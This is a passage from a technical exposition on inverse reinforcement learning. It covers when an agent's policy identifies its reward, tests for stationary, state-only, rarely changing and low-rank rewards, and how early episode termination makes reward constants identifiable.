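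The original policy passes the test because its log-odds fall from 1 to 0 in both states. The apparently purposeless agent described earlier tosses a fair coin at t = 0 and then switches with probability 0.99. It fails because its log-odds of heading for R rise from 0 to 4.6 in L but fall from 0 to −4.6 in R. No stationary reward can explain its behaviour, whatever the terminal reward.

For the general case, Shehab and colleagues write the inversion formula for each accessible state, each action and each time as a single system of linear equations whose unknowns are the stationary reward and the soft values. A stationary reward fits the policy if and only if this system has a solution.

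A stationary reward that fits is therefore evidence about the agent, unlike a time-dependent reward that fits. However, it is evidence about the model as a whole. If no stationary reward fits, the reward may have changed over time, but so may the temperature or the transitions, or the agent may not plan in the way the model assumes. If one does fit, some of the assumptions may still be wrong. The previous section showed this for the terminal reward, and it can also happen with the discount factor. In the two-state example, the original agent has γ = 1 and a reward of 1 in R. An agent with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 2 in R has the same policy for every horizon, because the doubled reward offsets the halved weight on the next step. An analyst who assumed γ = 0.5 for the original agent would therefore find a stationary reward that fits perfectly but is twice as large as the true one.

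## Testing identifiability by computer and estimating from limited data

Cycle lengths and visit counts explain why a policy determines a stationary reward in some environments but not in others. For a particular environment, a computer can check whether it does. The inversion formula is linear in the reward and the soft values, so finding every stationary reward that fits a policy is a linear algebra problem. Estimating the reward from recorded episodes requires more than solving these linear equations, because an estimated policy hardly ever fits a stationary reward exactly.

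### One system of equations

With g = 0, the inversion formula for a stationary reward rearranges to

r(s,a) − V_t(s) + γ(PV_{t+1})(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s), where V_T = 0.

The analyst knows the right side. With n states, m actions and T decisions, the left side contains mn unknown rewards and Tn unknown soft values. The equations for all actions, times and accessible states form the linear system introduced in the previous section. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab and colleagues write this system as Γx = Ξ, where x lists the rewards followed by the soft values, the matrix Γ holds their coefficients and the vector Ξ holds the right sides.

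To see whether any stationary reward fits, the analyst attaches Ξ to Γ as an extra column. If this increases the rank, the system has no solution.

If a solution exists, adding vectors in the kernel of Γ gives all the others. The first mn entries of x represent the reward, so keeping only those entries of each kernel vector gives the set of all stationary changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged in accessible states. This set always contains the constants, so the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the set has dimension 1.

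If every episode in the two-state example starts in L, there are four rewards, four soft values and six equations, because the agent can be in L at t = 0 and in either state at t = 1. The kernel has two dimensions. One direction raises all four rewards by the same amount and adjusts the soft values to match. The other changes only V_0(R), the soft value of a state that the agent never occupies at t = 0. Dropping the soft values removes the second direction, so the reward is identified up to a constant. In the three-state example with four decisions starting from A and no discounting, two dimensions remain after the soft values are dropped, one for adding a constant to all rewards and one for adding a bonus for being in A.

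The matrix Γ does not contain the policy or the temperature, so an analyst can run the identifiability test before collecting data and use it to choose a horizon or a set of starting states. A known nonzero terminal reward changes only the right-hand sides of the equations for the last decision, so it does not affect the kernel. If the transitions change over time, the equations for time t use P_t instead of P.

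### Why the test is fast

For a grid with 25 cells, 4 actions and 15 decisions, the system has 475 unknowns and at most 1,500 equations. Computing a kernel takes polynomially many operations in these sizes, and a fraction of a second for a problem this small.

The full action rank condition of Cao and colleagues refers to all possible action sequences. In the same grid, the first 14 actions affect where the agent makes its decisions, which gives 4^14 sequences, or about 268 million. Each further decision multiplies the number by four. Shehab and colleagues avoid listing these sequences by keeping the soft values as unknowns. Since V_{t+1}(s) accounts for everything that can happen after the agent reaches s, each equation involves only two neighbouring time steps. The equations also treat the actions in each state separately, so the test gives the right answer in the hub-and-rooms example,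 where a test based on fixed action sequences does not.

Listing the sequences makes the computation exponential, and a program could avoid that too. It could extend the sequences one action at a time, recording for each the discounted expected visits so far and the probabilities of the current state. Each action changes both linearly, so the program could discard any sequence whose record is a linear combination of records it has kept. In the grid it would never keep more than 50 sequences.

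### Three levels of identification

Identification up to a constant is the strictest of three levels that Shehab and colleagues distinguish. They call an environment:

- strongly identifiable if any two rewards with the same policy differ by one constant in every state and action;
- almost-strongly identifiable if the total rewards of all trajectories differ by one constant;
- weakly identifiable if these totals differ by a constant that may depend on the starting state.

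Each level implies the ones below it. Deterministic environments are always weakly identifiable, by the theorem of Kim and colleagues on trajectory totals.

The chessboard piece that moves one square at a time shows how the levels of identifiability differ. Suppose episodes can start on any square and rewards are not discounted. A bonus of 1 for each decision on a black square never changes the policy, so the environment is not strongly identifiable. With 20 decisions, the bonus adds 10 to the return of every trajectory, and the environment is almost-strongly identifiable. With 21 decisions, it adds 11 for trajectories that start on black and 10 for those that start on white, so the environment is only weakly identifiable.

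When transitions are random, even weak identifiability can fail, for example when every action leads to a uniformly random state. But a stationary reward can still be strongly identifiable in a random environment. The policy then determines the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant, which is impossible with random transitions if the reward may vary freely with time.

The two lower levels are harder to test because they concern individual trajectories, whose number typically grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab and colleagues reduce the memory required by taking a basis of the undetectable reward changes and going through the trajectories one by one, checking that each basis change adds the same total to all of them. This still takes exponential time. A backward recursion would be faster. For each basis change, it would compute the largest and smallest totals the agent could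 collect from each state. If the two are equal in every starting state for every basis change, the environment is weakly identifiable. If each basis change's total is also the same across starting states, the environment is almost-strongly identifiable.

### Grids and landmarks

As described earlier, the 5 by 5 grid is no longer strongly identifiable if the agent cannot stay in its cell, or if a wall along the left edge leaves the rewards beside it undetermined. The same happens if the episode starts inside a strip of cells that the agent can leave but not re-enter, and the undetectable reward changes are then in that strip.

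Shehab and colleagues then restore identifiability in the walled grid by assuming more about the reward. They place two landmarks in it, a burger joint and a charging station, and suppose that the reward depends only on the distances to them:

r(s,a) = −ω_1 · distance(s, burger joint) − ω_2 · distance(s, charging station).

Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. The analyst now has to find two weights instead of 100 separate rewards. A change to the reward can create ambiguity only if it leaves the policy unchanged and can be made by adjusting the weights. The changes beside the wall cannot be made this way, because adjusting a weight alters the reward across the whole grid. Every reported placement of the landmarks makes the reward identifiable from the bottom left corner.

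The policy identifies the reward exactly for three of the four landmark placements shown, and up to an additive constant for the fourth. The constant remains unknown only when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the distances from each cell to the two landmarks then add up to 8, so raising both weights by the same amount lowers every reward equally.

Exact identification depends on the assumed form of the reward, because the behaviour alone does not determine the reward. If the agent also received a fixed penalty at every step, its policy would be the same, and the analyst would infer the same weights and miss the penalty. The assumption can be tested, however. Far fewer policies fit a two-weight reward than fit an arbitrary stationary one, so if the agent cares about something other than the landmarks, the system will usually have no solution.

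### When the policy is only an estimate

If the analyst replaces the true probabilities in Ξ with frequencies from recorded episodes, small random errors almost always make the system inconsistent, because it has many more equations than unknowns. The existence test would then reject even an agent whose reward never changed. In their later paper on reward switches, Shehab and colleagues therefore relax the equations to allow for errors in the estimated policy.

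Errors can also greatly distort the recovered rewards in environments that pass the identifiability test. Cao and colleagues point out that stability depends on how close the linear system is to losing rank. In the two-state example where actions succeed with probability p, the analyst recovers the difference in reward between R and L by dividing the log-odds of aiming for R at the first decision by 2p − 1. The example passes the test at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.51, but the division multiplies an error in the log-odds by 1.25 in the first case and by 50 in the second.

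Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour fit the reward to the episodes directly, without estimating the policy first. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r_t(s,a) = θ·f_t(s,a), where θ is the vector of weights. The landmark reward has this form with d = 2, and any stationary reward has it with one feature for each state-action pair. As before, they use no discounting and a terminal reward of zero.

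Their method is the closest-to-optimal method from earlier sections, which they call min-max inverse reinforcement learning. It minimises the loss

L(θ) = J*(θ) − (average total reward of the recorded episodes under θ),

where J*(θ) is the best attainable expected reward plus weighted entropy. Apart from the expert's own entropy, which does not depend on θ, this is the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the expected total of that feature under the soft-optimal policy minus its average in the recorded episodes. At a minimum inside the allowed range of weights, the two are equal.

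### Curvature and undetectable directions

How precisely the data determine θ depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the loss is flat in some direction, the weights can move that way without making the fit worse. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian H, measures the curvature in every direction. For a change of weights ξ, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive

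ξᵀHξ = (1/λ) Σ_t E[ A_t(s_t,a_t)² ],

where A_t is the advantage of the agent's action when the reward change ξ·f is the only reward, and the expectation is over episodes of the soft-optimal policy.

H therefore equals λ times the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much can be learned about a parameter from a dataset. Fisher information is the mean square of the rate at which the log-probability of an episode changes with the parameter. For a soft-optimal agent, this rate is the sum of the advantages of its actions divided by λ. Advantages at different times are uncorrelated, so only the squared advantages remain when the sum is squared and averaged.

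The curvature is zero in a direction ξ exactly when the corresponding reward change gives, with probability one, no advantage to the actions the agent takes. By the equivalence theorem, such changes consist of a time-indexed potential plus arbitrary changes at states and actions the agent reaches with probability zero. So the kernel of H is the set of weight changes that leave the agent's observable behaviour the same.

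The true weights do not affect which directions these are. Every soft-optimal policy gives all actions positive probability, so they all reach the same states, and the unreached ones depend only on the environment and the starting states. An analyst can therefore test identifiability by computing H at θ = 0, where the agent chooses uniformly at random. (In continuous environments, a robot usually reaches any one exact position with probability zero, so the reward at a single point is never identified.)

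In the two-state example, let the only feature be 1 in R and 0 in L, with true weight 1. The second decision doesn't affect later reward, so it contributes nothing to H. At the first decision, the agent chooses to go to R with probability 0.731, which gives H = 0.731 × 0.269 ≈ 0.197. If the feature were 1 in both states, every advantage would be zero, so H would be zero.

With N episodes, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(0.197N) at λ = 1, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 510 episodes. At λ = 10, it takes about 40,000, because the agent behaves almost randomly and its preference for R hardly shows. At λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 22,000, but the agent is so consistent that it would fail to head for R only about once in that many episodes. In 100 episodes, it would almost certainly never fail. The fit would then keep improving as the weight rose, so the estimate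 would be whatever upper limit the analyst had set.

### How fast the error falls

Under the following assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error for a finite number of episodes. The episodes are independent, the features and weights are bounded, and H has positive curvature in every direction at θ*, the best weights for an analyst with unlimited data. If N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

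(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C · [ D log(1/δ)/N + B² log²(1/δ)/(μN²) ],

where θ̂ is the estimate and C is a numerical constant. B bounds the feature totals, μ is the smallest curvature, and D is the effective dimension, which combines the variability of the feature totals with the curvature. For large N the first term dominates, so the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N. The same rate holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the fitted agent, beyond what the best weights would leave. Earlier bounds fell only as 1/√N and grew with the square of the horizon.

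The curvature assumption fails for an unrestricted stationary reward, because adding a constant to the reward can never be detected. The analyst can fix this by removing the undetectable directions and applying the result to the rest. The result does not require the expert to be soft-optimal for any of the candidate rewards or to visit every state often.

That last point holds because the bound weights each error by its effect on behaviour, so a large error in the reward of a rarely visited state adds little to it. An analyst who only wants to imitate the expert in the same environment can ignore such errors. One who wants the reward itself has to divide the bound by the smallest curvature, which can be tiny and make the resulting bound large.

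With deterministic transitions and an expert that is soft-optimal for one of the candidates, D = λd, and no other method can do much better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with a lower bound that holds even if the true weights are known to lie in a neighbourhood of some starting guess, however small. Once N is large, every estimator has a squared error of at least a constant times λd/N, with probability at least one half, for some weights in that neighbourhood.

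The amount of data needed depends on the number of identifiable parameters, d. By classical theory, when the model is correct, a maximum-likelihood fit to N episodes has an expected divergence of about d/(2N). In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 decisions, a time-dependent reward has 600 identifiable parameters and a strongly identifiable stationary reward has 39, provided that every state is accessible at every time. At a divergence of 0.01, the fitted and true probabilities of any event differ by at most about 7 percentage points. Reaching that level takes roughly 30,000 episodes for the time-dependent reward and 2,000 for the stationary one. With two features it takes about 100, although the approximation is rough for so few episodes.

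### Two estimates from the same episodes

As shown earlier, maximum likelihood and the min-max method can give different answers on a finite sample when transitions are random.

Suppose that in the two-state example actions succeed with probability 0.9, all episodes start in L, and the analyst wants to estimate the reward for being in R. In 100 recorded episodes, the agent aims for R in 69 and arrives there in 70. Maximum likelihood uses the 69 choices. The log-odds of aiming for R are 0.80, and dividing by 2p − 1 = 0.8 gives a reward of 1.00. The min-max method matches feature totals, and the only feature here counts decisions made in R, so it uses the 70 arrivals. To produce that many on average, the agent would have to aim for R 75% of the time, which implies a reward of 1.37. With 69 of 100 choices aimed at R, about 65 arrivals would be expected, so the min-max estimate is higher because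 chance transitions produced about five extra arrivals.

The table shows roughly how many episodes each method needs for a standard error of 0.1 when the true reward is 1 and λ = 1.

| Probability that an action succeeds | Maximum likelihood | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 730 | 1,200 |
| 0.75 | 1,700 | 7,100 |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 255,000 |
| 0.51 | 1 million | 2.5 billion |

Both methods need more data as the agent loses control, but the increase is much larger for the min-max method because where the agent ends up depends more on chance. In the general theory, this appears as an extra term in the effective dimension D, which grows with the randomness of the transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a similar analysis of maximum likelihood would avoid the extra term, but they have not done this analysis.

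The min-max method is easier to compute than maximum likelihood because its loss is convex. In a counterexample by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the negative log-likelihood of a single recorded episode is 1.29 under one reward, 1.48 under another and 1.64 under the reward halfway between them, so the maximum-likelihood loss is not convex. Their guarantee for maximum likelihood is also weaker when no candidate reward explains the expert, because it then depends on the largest ratio between the expert's trajectory probabilities and those of the best candidate, which can be infinite. It is not known whether any method can match the accuracy of maximum likelihood and still be computed efficiently under random transitions, even in small finite environments.

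## Other restrictions: state-only rewards, few changes and few features

Rewards often change during an episode. A thirsty mouse values water less once it has drunk, and a commuter cares more about speed as a deadline approaches. If an analyst cannot assume a stationary reward, the ambiguity is again one free number per state and time step, and the analyst needs another assumption to remove it. The analyst might assume that the reward depends only on the state, changes only a few times, or combines a few patterns whose strengths vary.

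### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the running reward is r_t(s), which may vary with time but is the same for every action. The inversion formula becomes

r_t(s) = λ log π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) − γ(P_t V_{t+1})(s,a).

The left side does not contain the action, so the right side must give the same number for every action. Subtracting the equation for action b from the one for action a leaves

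λ log( π_t(a|s) / π_t(b|s) ) = γ[ (P_t V_{t+1})(s,a) − (P_t V_{t+1})(s,b) ].

The analyst knows the left side and the transitions, so this is a set of linear equations for V_{t+1}. If γ > 0, any two solutions differ by a function whose expected value at the next state does not depend on the action. These functions form the common kernel of the differences between the actions' transition matrices. This kernel always contains the constant functions.

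If it contains nothing else, the policy determines V_1, ..., V_T, each up to a constant. V_T is the terminal reward g. Substituting the soft values into the first equation then gives r_1, ..., r_{T−1}, each up to a constant. The constants can differ between time steps because the agent cannot avoid a bonus that it receives in every state. r_0 remains unknown because it depends only on where the agent starts and so has no effect on behaviour.

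Cao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for stationary rewards and an infinite horizon, where the same kernel condition is both necessary and sufficient. They mention in a footnote that the same method gives finite-horizon versions. The condition is necessary here too, because if the common kernel contains a non-constant function φ, adding φ to the reward at time t+1 and subtracting γPφ from the reward at time t leaves the policy the same. Both changes depend only on the state.

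With 10 states and 20 decisions, a state-only reward and an unknown g have 210 values between them. The policy determines all but 30 of these, namely the 10 values of r_0 and one constant for each of the other 20 functions. With rewards that may also depend on the action, 210 numbers remained free. (For a stationary reward with a known g, assuming that it is state-only gains nothing, because the rewards that fit already differ only by state bonuses.)

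In the two-state example, the choices at t = 1 show that g(R) = g(L), and those at t = 0 show that the reward for the second decision must be 1 higher in R than in L. Earlier, we needed a known g and a stationary reward to find this difference, but here we need neither. The choices do not determine the reward for making the first decision in R, which could be 1 or 50.

The assumption of a state-only reward is testable because it requires the log-odds of heading for R to be the same in L and in R at each time step. The original policy meets this requirement, but that does not confirm the assumption, since the agent that receives 1 for choosing R and loses 1 for ending there has the same policy.

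The equations usually have no exact solution when the policy is estimated. If there is none, Cao and colleagues suggest solving for the soft values by least squares, which in a sense makes the resulting reward depend as little as possible on the action.

### Linked states

When transitions are deterministic, the common kernel contains only constants exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Links matter because the agent's choice between two possible next states reveals the difference in their soft values.

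A connected maze meets the condition if the agent can stay where it is and walk the corridors both ways. From any junction, it can remain there or move to a neighbouring one, which links the two. On the chessboard with one-square moves, all squares of the same colour are linked, but no black square is linked to a white one. In the three-state example, the agent has a choice only in A, so only B and C are linked. One can raise the reward in A at time t+1 and lower the reward in B at time t without affecting the policy, since B always leads to A and no other state does. A longer horizon doesn't remove this freedom, whereas with a stationary reward and a known g, three decisions were enough in this environment.

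The linking condition comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017). They wanted rewards that would still produce good behaviour after the environment changed, and proved that a reward can do this for every possible change only if it is state-only. They also stated that if all states are linked, any state-only reward that fits the policy equals the true one up to a constant.

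The proof of this second claim assumes that all states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. That is correct for deterministic transitions, where the agent chooses among those states. When transitions are random, one action can lead to different states, and only the expected potential has to be the same for every action. For example, in the environment of Kim and colleagues where every action leads to a uniformly random state, every state is linked to every other, but the agent chooses actions uniformly at random whatever the state rewards are.

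Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what role the actions play, and that their condition is insufficient on some readings. In the corrected version, linking is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. In other cases, the analyst has to check the kernel itself. Gleave and Toyer also avoid the problem by restricting their version of the theorem to deterministic transitions.

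Two later papers, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), replace linking with the condition that the matrix P − I has rank n−1, where P holds the transition probabilities between the n states and I is the identity matrix. This condition is not sufficient by itself either, because a condition on one transition matrix cannot show whether different actions have different effects. For example, the uniformly random environment satisfies the condition, since only constant functions equal their own average everywhere.

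The flaw in the proof did not affect the small test that Fu and colleagues ran. In environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions, they recovered the true state reward up to a constant. Comparing the four actions in each state gives 48 equations for the 16 soft values, and with random transitions these equations almost surely determine the values up to a constant.

Their results on simulated robots suggest that the restriction can also reduce performance. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, their method scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. The standard reward for this task includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot represent, although that may not explain the whole gap.

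### Rewards that change rarely

If the reward may depend on the action, an analyst can instead look for the reward that changes least often over time. Shehab and colleagues (2025) search the equivalence class for a reward with r_t = r_{t+1} at as many time steps as possible. They justify this by Occam's razor and by noting that less erratic rewards are easier to interpret. Minimising the number of changes under linear constraints is generally hard, but they show that this case can be solved exactly and quickly.

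Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Set the soft value at time T to zero.
2. Find the earliest time j such that a single reward explains every decision from j to the end.
3. Pick one such reward and compute its soft values back to time j.
4. Treat the soft value at j as the terminal reward for the decisions before j, and repeat until t = 0.

Each test in the second step checks whether a system of linear equations has a solution, as in the test for a stationary reward. A reward that explains a stretch of decisions also explains any shorter stretch within it, so if starting at j fails, every earlier start fails too. The algorithm can therefore search for j by bisection, halving the range of candidates with each test, instead of trying every value. With 50 decisions, it needs about six tests per stretch.

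Taking the longest possible stretch each time cannot make the earlier decisions harder to explain. The reward chosen for a stretch in step 3 determines the end value for the stretch before it, but a time-constant potential can absorb any change in that value, as it did for unknown terminal rewards.

No other solution has fewer changes. The algorithm places the last change as early as possible, so any other solution has its last change at the same time or later. Suppose the same is true of the i-th change from the end. If another solution placed its (i+1)-th change from the end earlier than the algorithm did, one of its rewards would have to explain a stretch that no single reward can explain. By induction, each change in the other solution, counting from the end, comes at the same time as the algorithm's or later, so the other solution needs at least as many changes to reach t = 0.

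This proves that the number of changes is minimal, but not that the reward is correct, or even that the changes are at the right times. For example, suppose the two-state example has six decisions, with g = 0. The reward for each decision made in R is 1 at t = 0, 1 and 2 and 2 at t = 3, 4 and 5, while the reward in L is always 0. The log-odds of heading for R equal the difference in reward between R and L at the next step, so they are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0.

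The algorithm tests the starting times 5, 2, 0 and 1. A single reward explains the decisions from t = 2 onward but not from t = 1, so the algorithm places the change at t = 2, one step too early. The next table compares its explanation with the true reward for the first decisions.

| Time | Reward | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
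| 0 and 1 | Inferred | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Inferred | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two rewards agree from t = 3 onward. Both change once and fit the policy exactly, so we cannot choose between them by preferring fewer changes. This ambiguity arises in any environment when a change affects only the rewards for being in certain states. The new reward also fits the decision just before the change, because the agent's action does not affect the state reward at that moment. An analyst who knew that the reward was state-only could read the correct time, t = 3, from the log-odds.

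### How much data the search needs

When the policy is only an estimate, Shehab and colleagues let each log-probability differ from its estimated value by at most a margin that shrinks as the number of observations grows. They look for the fewest changes that fit within these margins.

They tested this in a 5 by 5 grid with five actions (four directions and staying put) and random wind that sometimes pushes the agent into a neighbouring cell. Each episode has 50 decisions, and the reward changes at five randomly chosen times. The first reward has a random value between 0 and 1 for each cell and action. Each change adds a random amount to every value, up to a limit that ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. The table gives averages over ten reward functions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for a random division.

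| Episodes | Adjusted Rand index | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.674 | 3.0 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

With the exact policy, the algorithm finds all five changes at the right times. It does not date any of them too early, as it did in the two-state example. Each change affects all 125 combinations of cell and action separately, so the new reward has almost no chance of also explaining an earlier decision.

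With less data, the algorithm finds too few changes, never too many, because the margins on the log-probabilities are wider. If visits are spread evenly over the cells and an action has probability 0.2, the margin on its log-probability is about 0.02 with 8 million episodes and 0.14 with 200,000. A margin of 0.14 is as large as many of the changes in the reward, so a single reward can fit the data before and after such a change.

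Eight million episodes contain 400 million decisions, which is feasible in a simulator but far beyond any study of animals or people. The method needs this much data partly because its conservative margins are computed separately for each cell and time step and must hold with 99.99% confidence. A method that pooled information across time steps might need much less.

### Rewards built from a few unknown features

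A reward that drifts continuously has no long constant stretches, but it may still have a simple structure. Suppose that

r_t(s,a) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s,a),

where each u_k is a fixed feature, such as being near water, and α_{k,t} is its weight at time t. When the features are known, as in the landmark example, only the weights have to be found. Shehab and colleagues consider the case where the features are unknown too.

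Searching for features and weights together is difficult because they multiply each other. Shehab and colleagues avoid this by writing the rewards as a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each time step. If the reward uses K features, every column is a linear combination of the same K vectors, so the matrix has rank at most K. The smallest number of features that can explain the policy is therefore the lowest rank of any matrix in the equivalence class. The columns of that lowest-rank matrix give the features and weights, though many sets of features span the same space.

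Minimising the rank is still hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm instead. The singular values of a matrix measure its size along independent directions. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The nuclear norm is convex, so a standard solver can find its minimum over the equivalence class. A matrix with a small nuclear norm tends to have few non-zero singular values, but it does not have to.

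Both criteria can fail in the original two-state example with two decisions. The true reward has rank 1, since its two columns are identical, but two very different rewards also have rank 1:

- The agent gets nothing for its first decision. For its second, it gains 0.5 if it is in R and loses 0.5 if it is in L.
- The agent gains 0.5 if its first decision takes it to R or keeps it there, and loses 0.5 otherwise. It gets nothing for its second decision.

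These two rewards have a nuclear norm of 1, the lowest in the class. Any weighted average of them also has a nuclear norm of 1, although the equally weighted average has rank 2. The true reward has a nuclear norm of 2, so the method would never return it.

Longer episodes and more actions make the few-features assumption much more restrictive. In the 5 by 5 grid with 50 decisions, a reward with two features has 346 independent numbers, while the policy provides 5,000, so a wrong two-feature reward is unlikely to fit by chance. But if the true reward has many features, the method will still return the member of the class with the smallest norm, and that reward will fit the policy perfectly.

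In their second experiment, Shehab and colleagues used two true features, one for a home cell in the top left corner and one for a water cell at the bottom. The weights followed a random walk. The method recovered both features and their weights, but they aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. The match therefore shows that the method found the right space of features. An analyst without the true features would not know which combination of the recovered features represents "home" and which represents "water".

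### Smoothly changing goals in mice

The home and water features come from *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022). In that paper, the reward depends only on the state and is a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location. A random-walk prior makes the weights change slowly, on the grounds that thirst and fatigue build up gradually compared with individual decisions. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and the weights, and chooses the number of maps by how well the model predicts held-out episodes.

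Ashwood and colleagues applied it to mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. From ten thirsty mice, they selected 200 similar trajectories and found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. Ten other mice were not thirsty and had no water port. Their behaviour gave a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the maze and penalised staying at home. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods that assume a stationary reward.

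Ashwood and colleagues note that they can recover the reward only up to a constant at each time step. This resembles the finite-horizon result for state-only rewards, but they model planning differently. As they write it, the value equation at time t uses the reward at time t for all future steps, so the modelled mouse plans as if its current goals would never change, although they do. A soft-optimal agent anticipates the change, and may head for home while it still values water more than home.

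Other papers make different assumptions for similar data. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets the animal switch between distinct rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also allows switches, and lets decisions depend on the animal's history as well as its current state. Predicting held-out behaviour can show that one of these models fits badly, but it cannot distinguish between two rewards in the same equivalence class.

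### Using the inferred reward in a changed grid

Shehab and colleagues also tested whether their low-rank reward predicts behaviour in new environments. They inferred the reward in the open grid, then computed the soft-optimal policy for two altered grids, one with added walls and one with sticky cells where every action fails to move the agent with probability 0.8. They compared the results with those from the method of Ashwood and colleagues and from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which received the true features but assumes a stationary reward.

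The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories generated with the true reward in the altered grid, so higher is better. They appear to be averages per decision. If so, choosing uniformly among the five actions would score −1.61.

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy from the open grid, reused | −1.285 | −1.302 |
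| Ashwood and colleagues | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Stationary reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closes 94% of the gap between the reused policy's score and the best possible score in the grid with walls, and 73% in the sticky grid. Reusing the old policy works better than the stationary reward in both grids, and better than the method of Ashwood and colleagues in the grid with walls.

The comparison is uneven. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the method of Ashwood and colleagues far fewer demonstrations because it does not scale well, although it received five times as many as in its original test. Ashwood's method also assumes an agent that doesn't anticipate changes in its reward, whereas the agent in this experiment does. And the true reward had exactly two features, the case the low-rank method is designed for.

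Simply comparing the actions' log-probabilities would probably have done even better. The true reward in this experiment depends only on the state, and the agent can stay in its cell. If the wind does not depend on the chosen action, this comparison recovers the reward exactly at every time step after the first, up to a constant at each step. Neither those constants nor the first reward affects behaviour in the altered grids, so an analyst with the exact policy could match the best possible score in both. The comparison requires knowing that the reward is state-only, which the low-rank method does not assume.

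## Episodes that can end early, and payoffs known in advance

So far, every episode has lasted exactly T decisions. Many real episodes can end sooner, as when a walking robot falls over, a borrower defaults on a mortgage, or a language model produces the marker that ends its text. An agent that can end the episode weighs the value of continuing against the payoff from ending. If the analyst knows that payoff, the agent's choices reveal the soft values that the policy otherwise leaves undetermined.

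### Fixed clocks and absorbing states

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) distinguishes episodes that stop at a terminal time from episodes that stop when the agent enters a terminal state. We can describe both with the same horizon T. When an episode ends early, the agent moves to an absorbing state, "end", where it stays until time T and receives zero reward. It must have only one action there, because otherwise the entropy bonus would give it a reason to end early. With four actions and λ = 1, for example, the bonus would add log 4 ≈ 1.386 at each remaining step.

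Suppose two rewards are both zero in the absorbing state "end", at every step and at time T. If they produce the same policy, the equivalence theorem requires φ_t(end) = γφ_{t+1}(end) and φ_T(end) = 0, so the potential at "end" is zero at all times.

Grześ shows what can happen when a designer ignores this condition. The agent can end the episode by moving to goal X for a reward of 0 or to goal Y for a reward of 100. The designer adds shaping with a potential of 1,000 at X, 10 at Y and 0 at the current state. Moving to X now earns 1,000γ and moving to Y earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers X whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because the shaping rewards telescope and leave the term γ^N Φ(s_N), where N is the number of moves in the episode.

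An earlier fix was to give no shaping reward for the final move. Grześ points out that this only shifts the problem back a step, because the sum then ends with the potential of the state before the goal. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

A potential that has the same non-zero value c at every ending is harmless without discounting, because every episode gains the same c. With discounting, an episode that ends after N moves gains γ^N c, which depends on when it ends. If γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the agent gains 9 by ending after one move and about 3.5 by ending after ten.

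### When the constant becomes identifiable

When every episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to every reward never changes the policy, because the agent collects c exactly T times whatever it does. If episodes can end early, the payoff after ending is known to be zero, and c is added only to the rewards for decisions made before the end, then an agent that delays the end collects c more often.

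To find out when this affects the policy, let n_t(s) be the expected discounted number of decisions still to come, including the current one. The change is undetectable only if φ_t(s) = c·n_t(s) is a valid potential, which requires

n_t(s) = 1 + γ Σ_{s′≠end} P(s′|s,a) n_{t+1}(s′)

to be the same for every action. At the last decision n_{T−1}(s) = 1. One step earlier the right side is 1 + γ(1 − q(s,a)), where q(s,a) is the probability that action a ends the episode, so q must not depend on the action. Going back another step, the agent must also be unable to steer towards states where ending is more likely. With stationary transitions and γ > 0, the constant is therefore undetectable exactly when no action changes the chance that the episode will still be running at any later decision.

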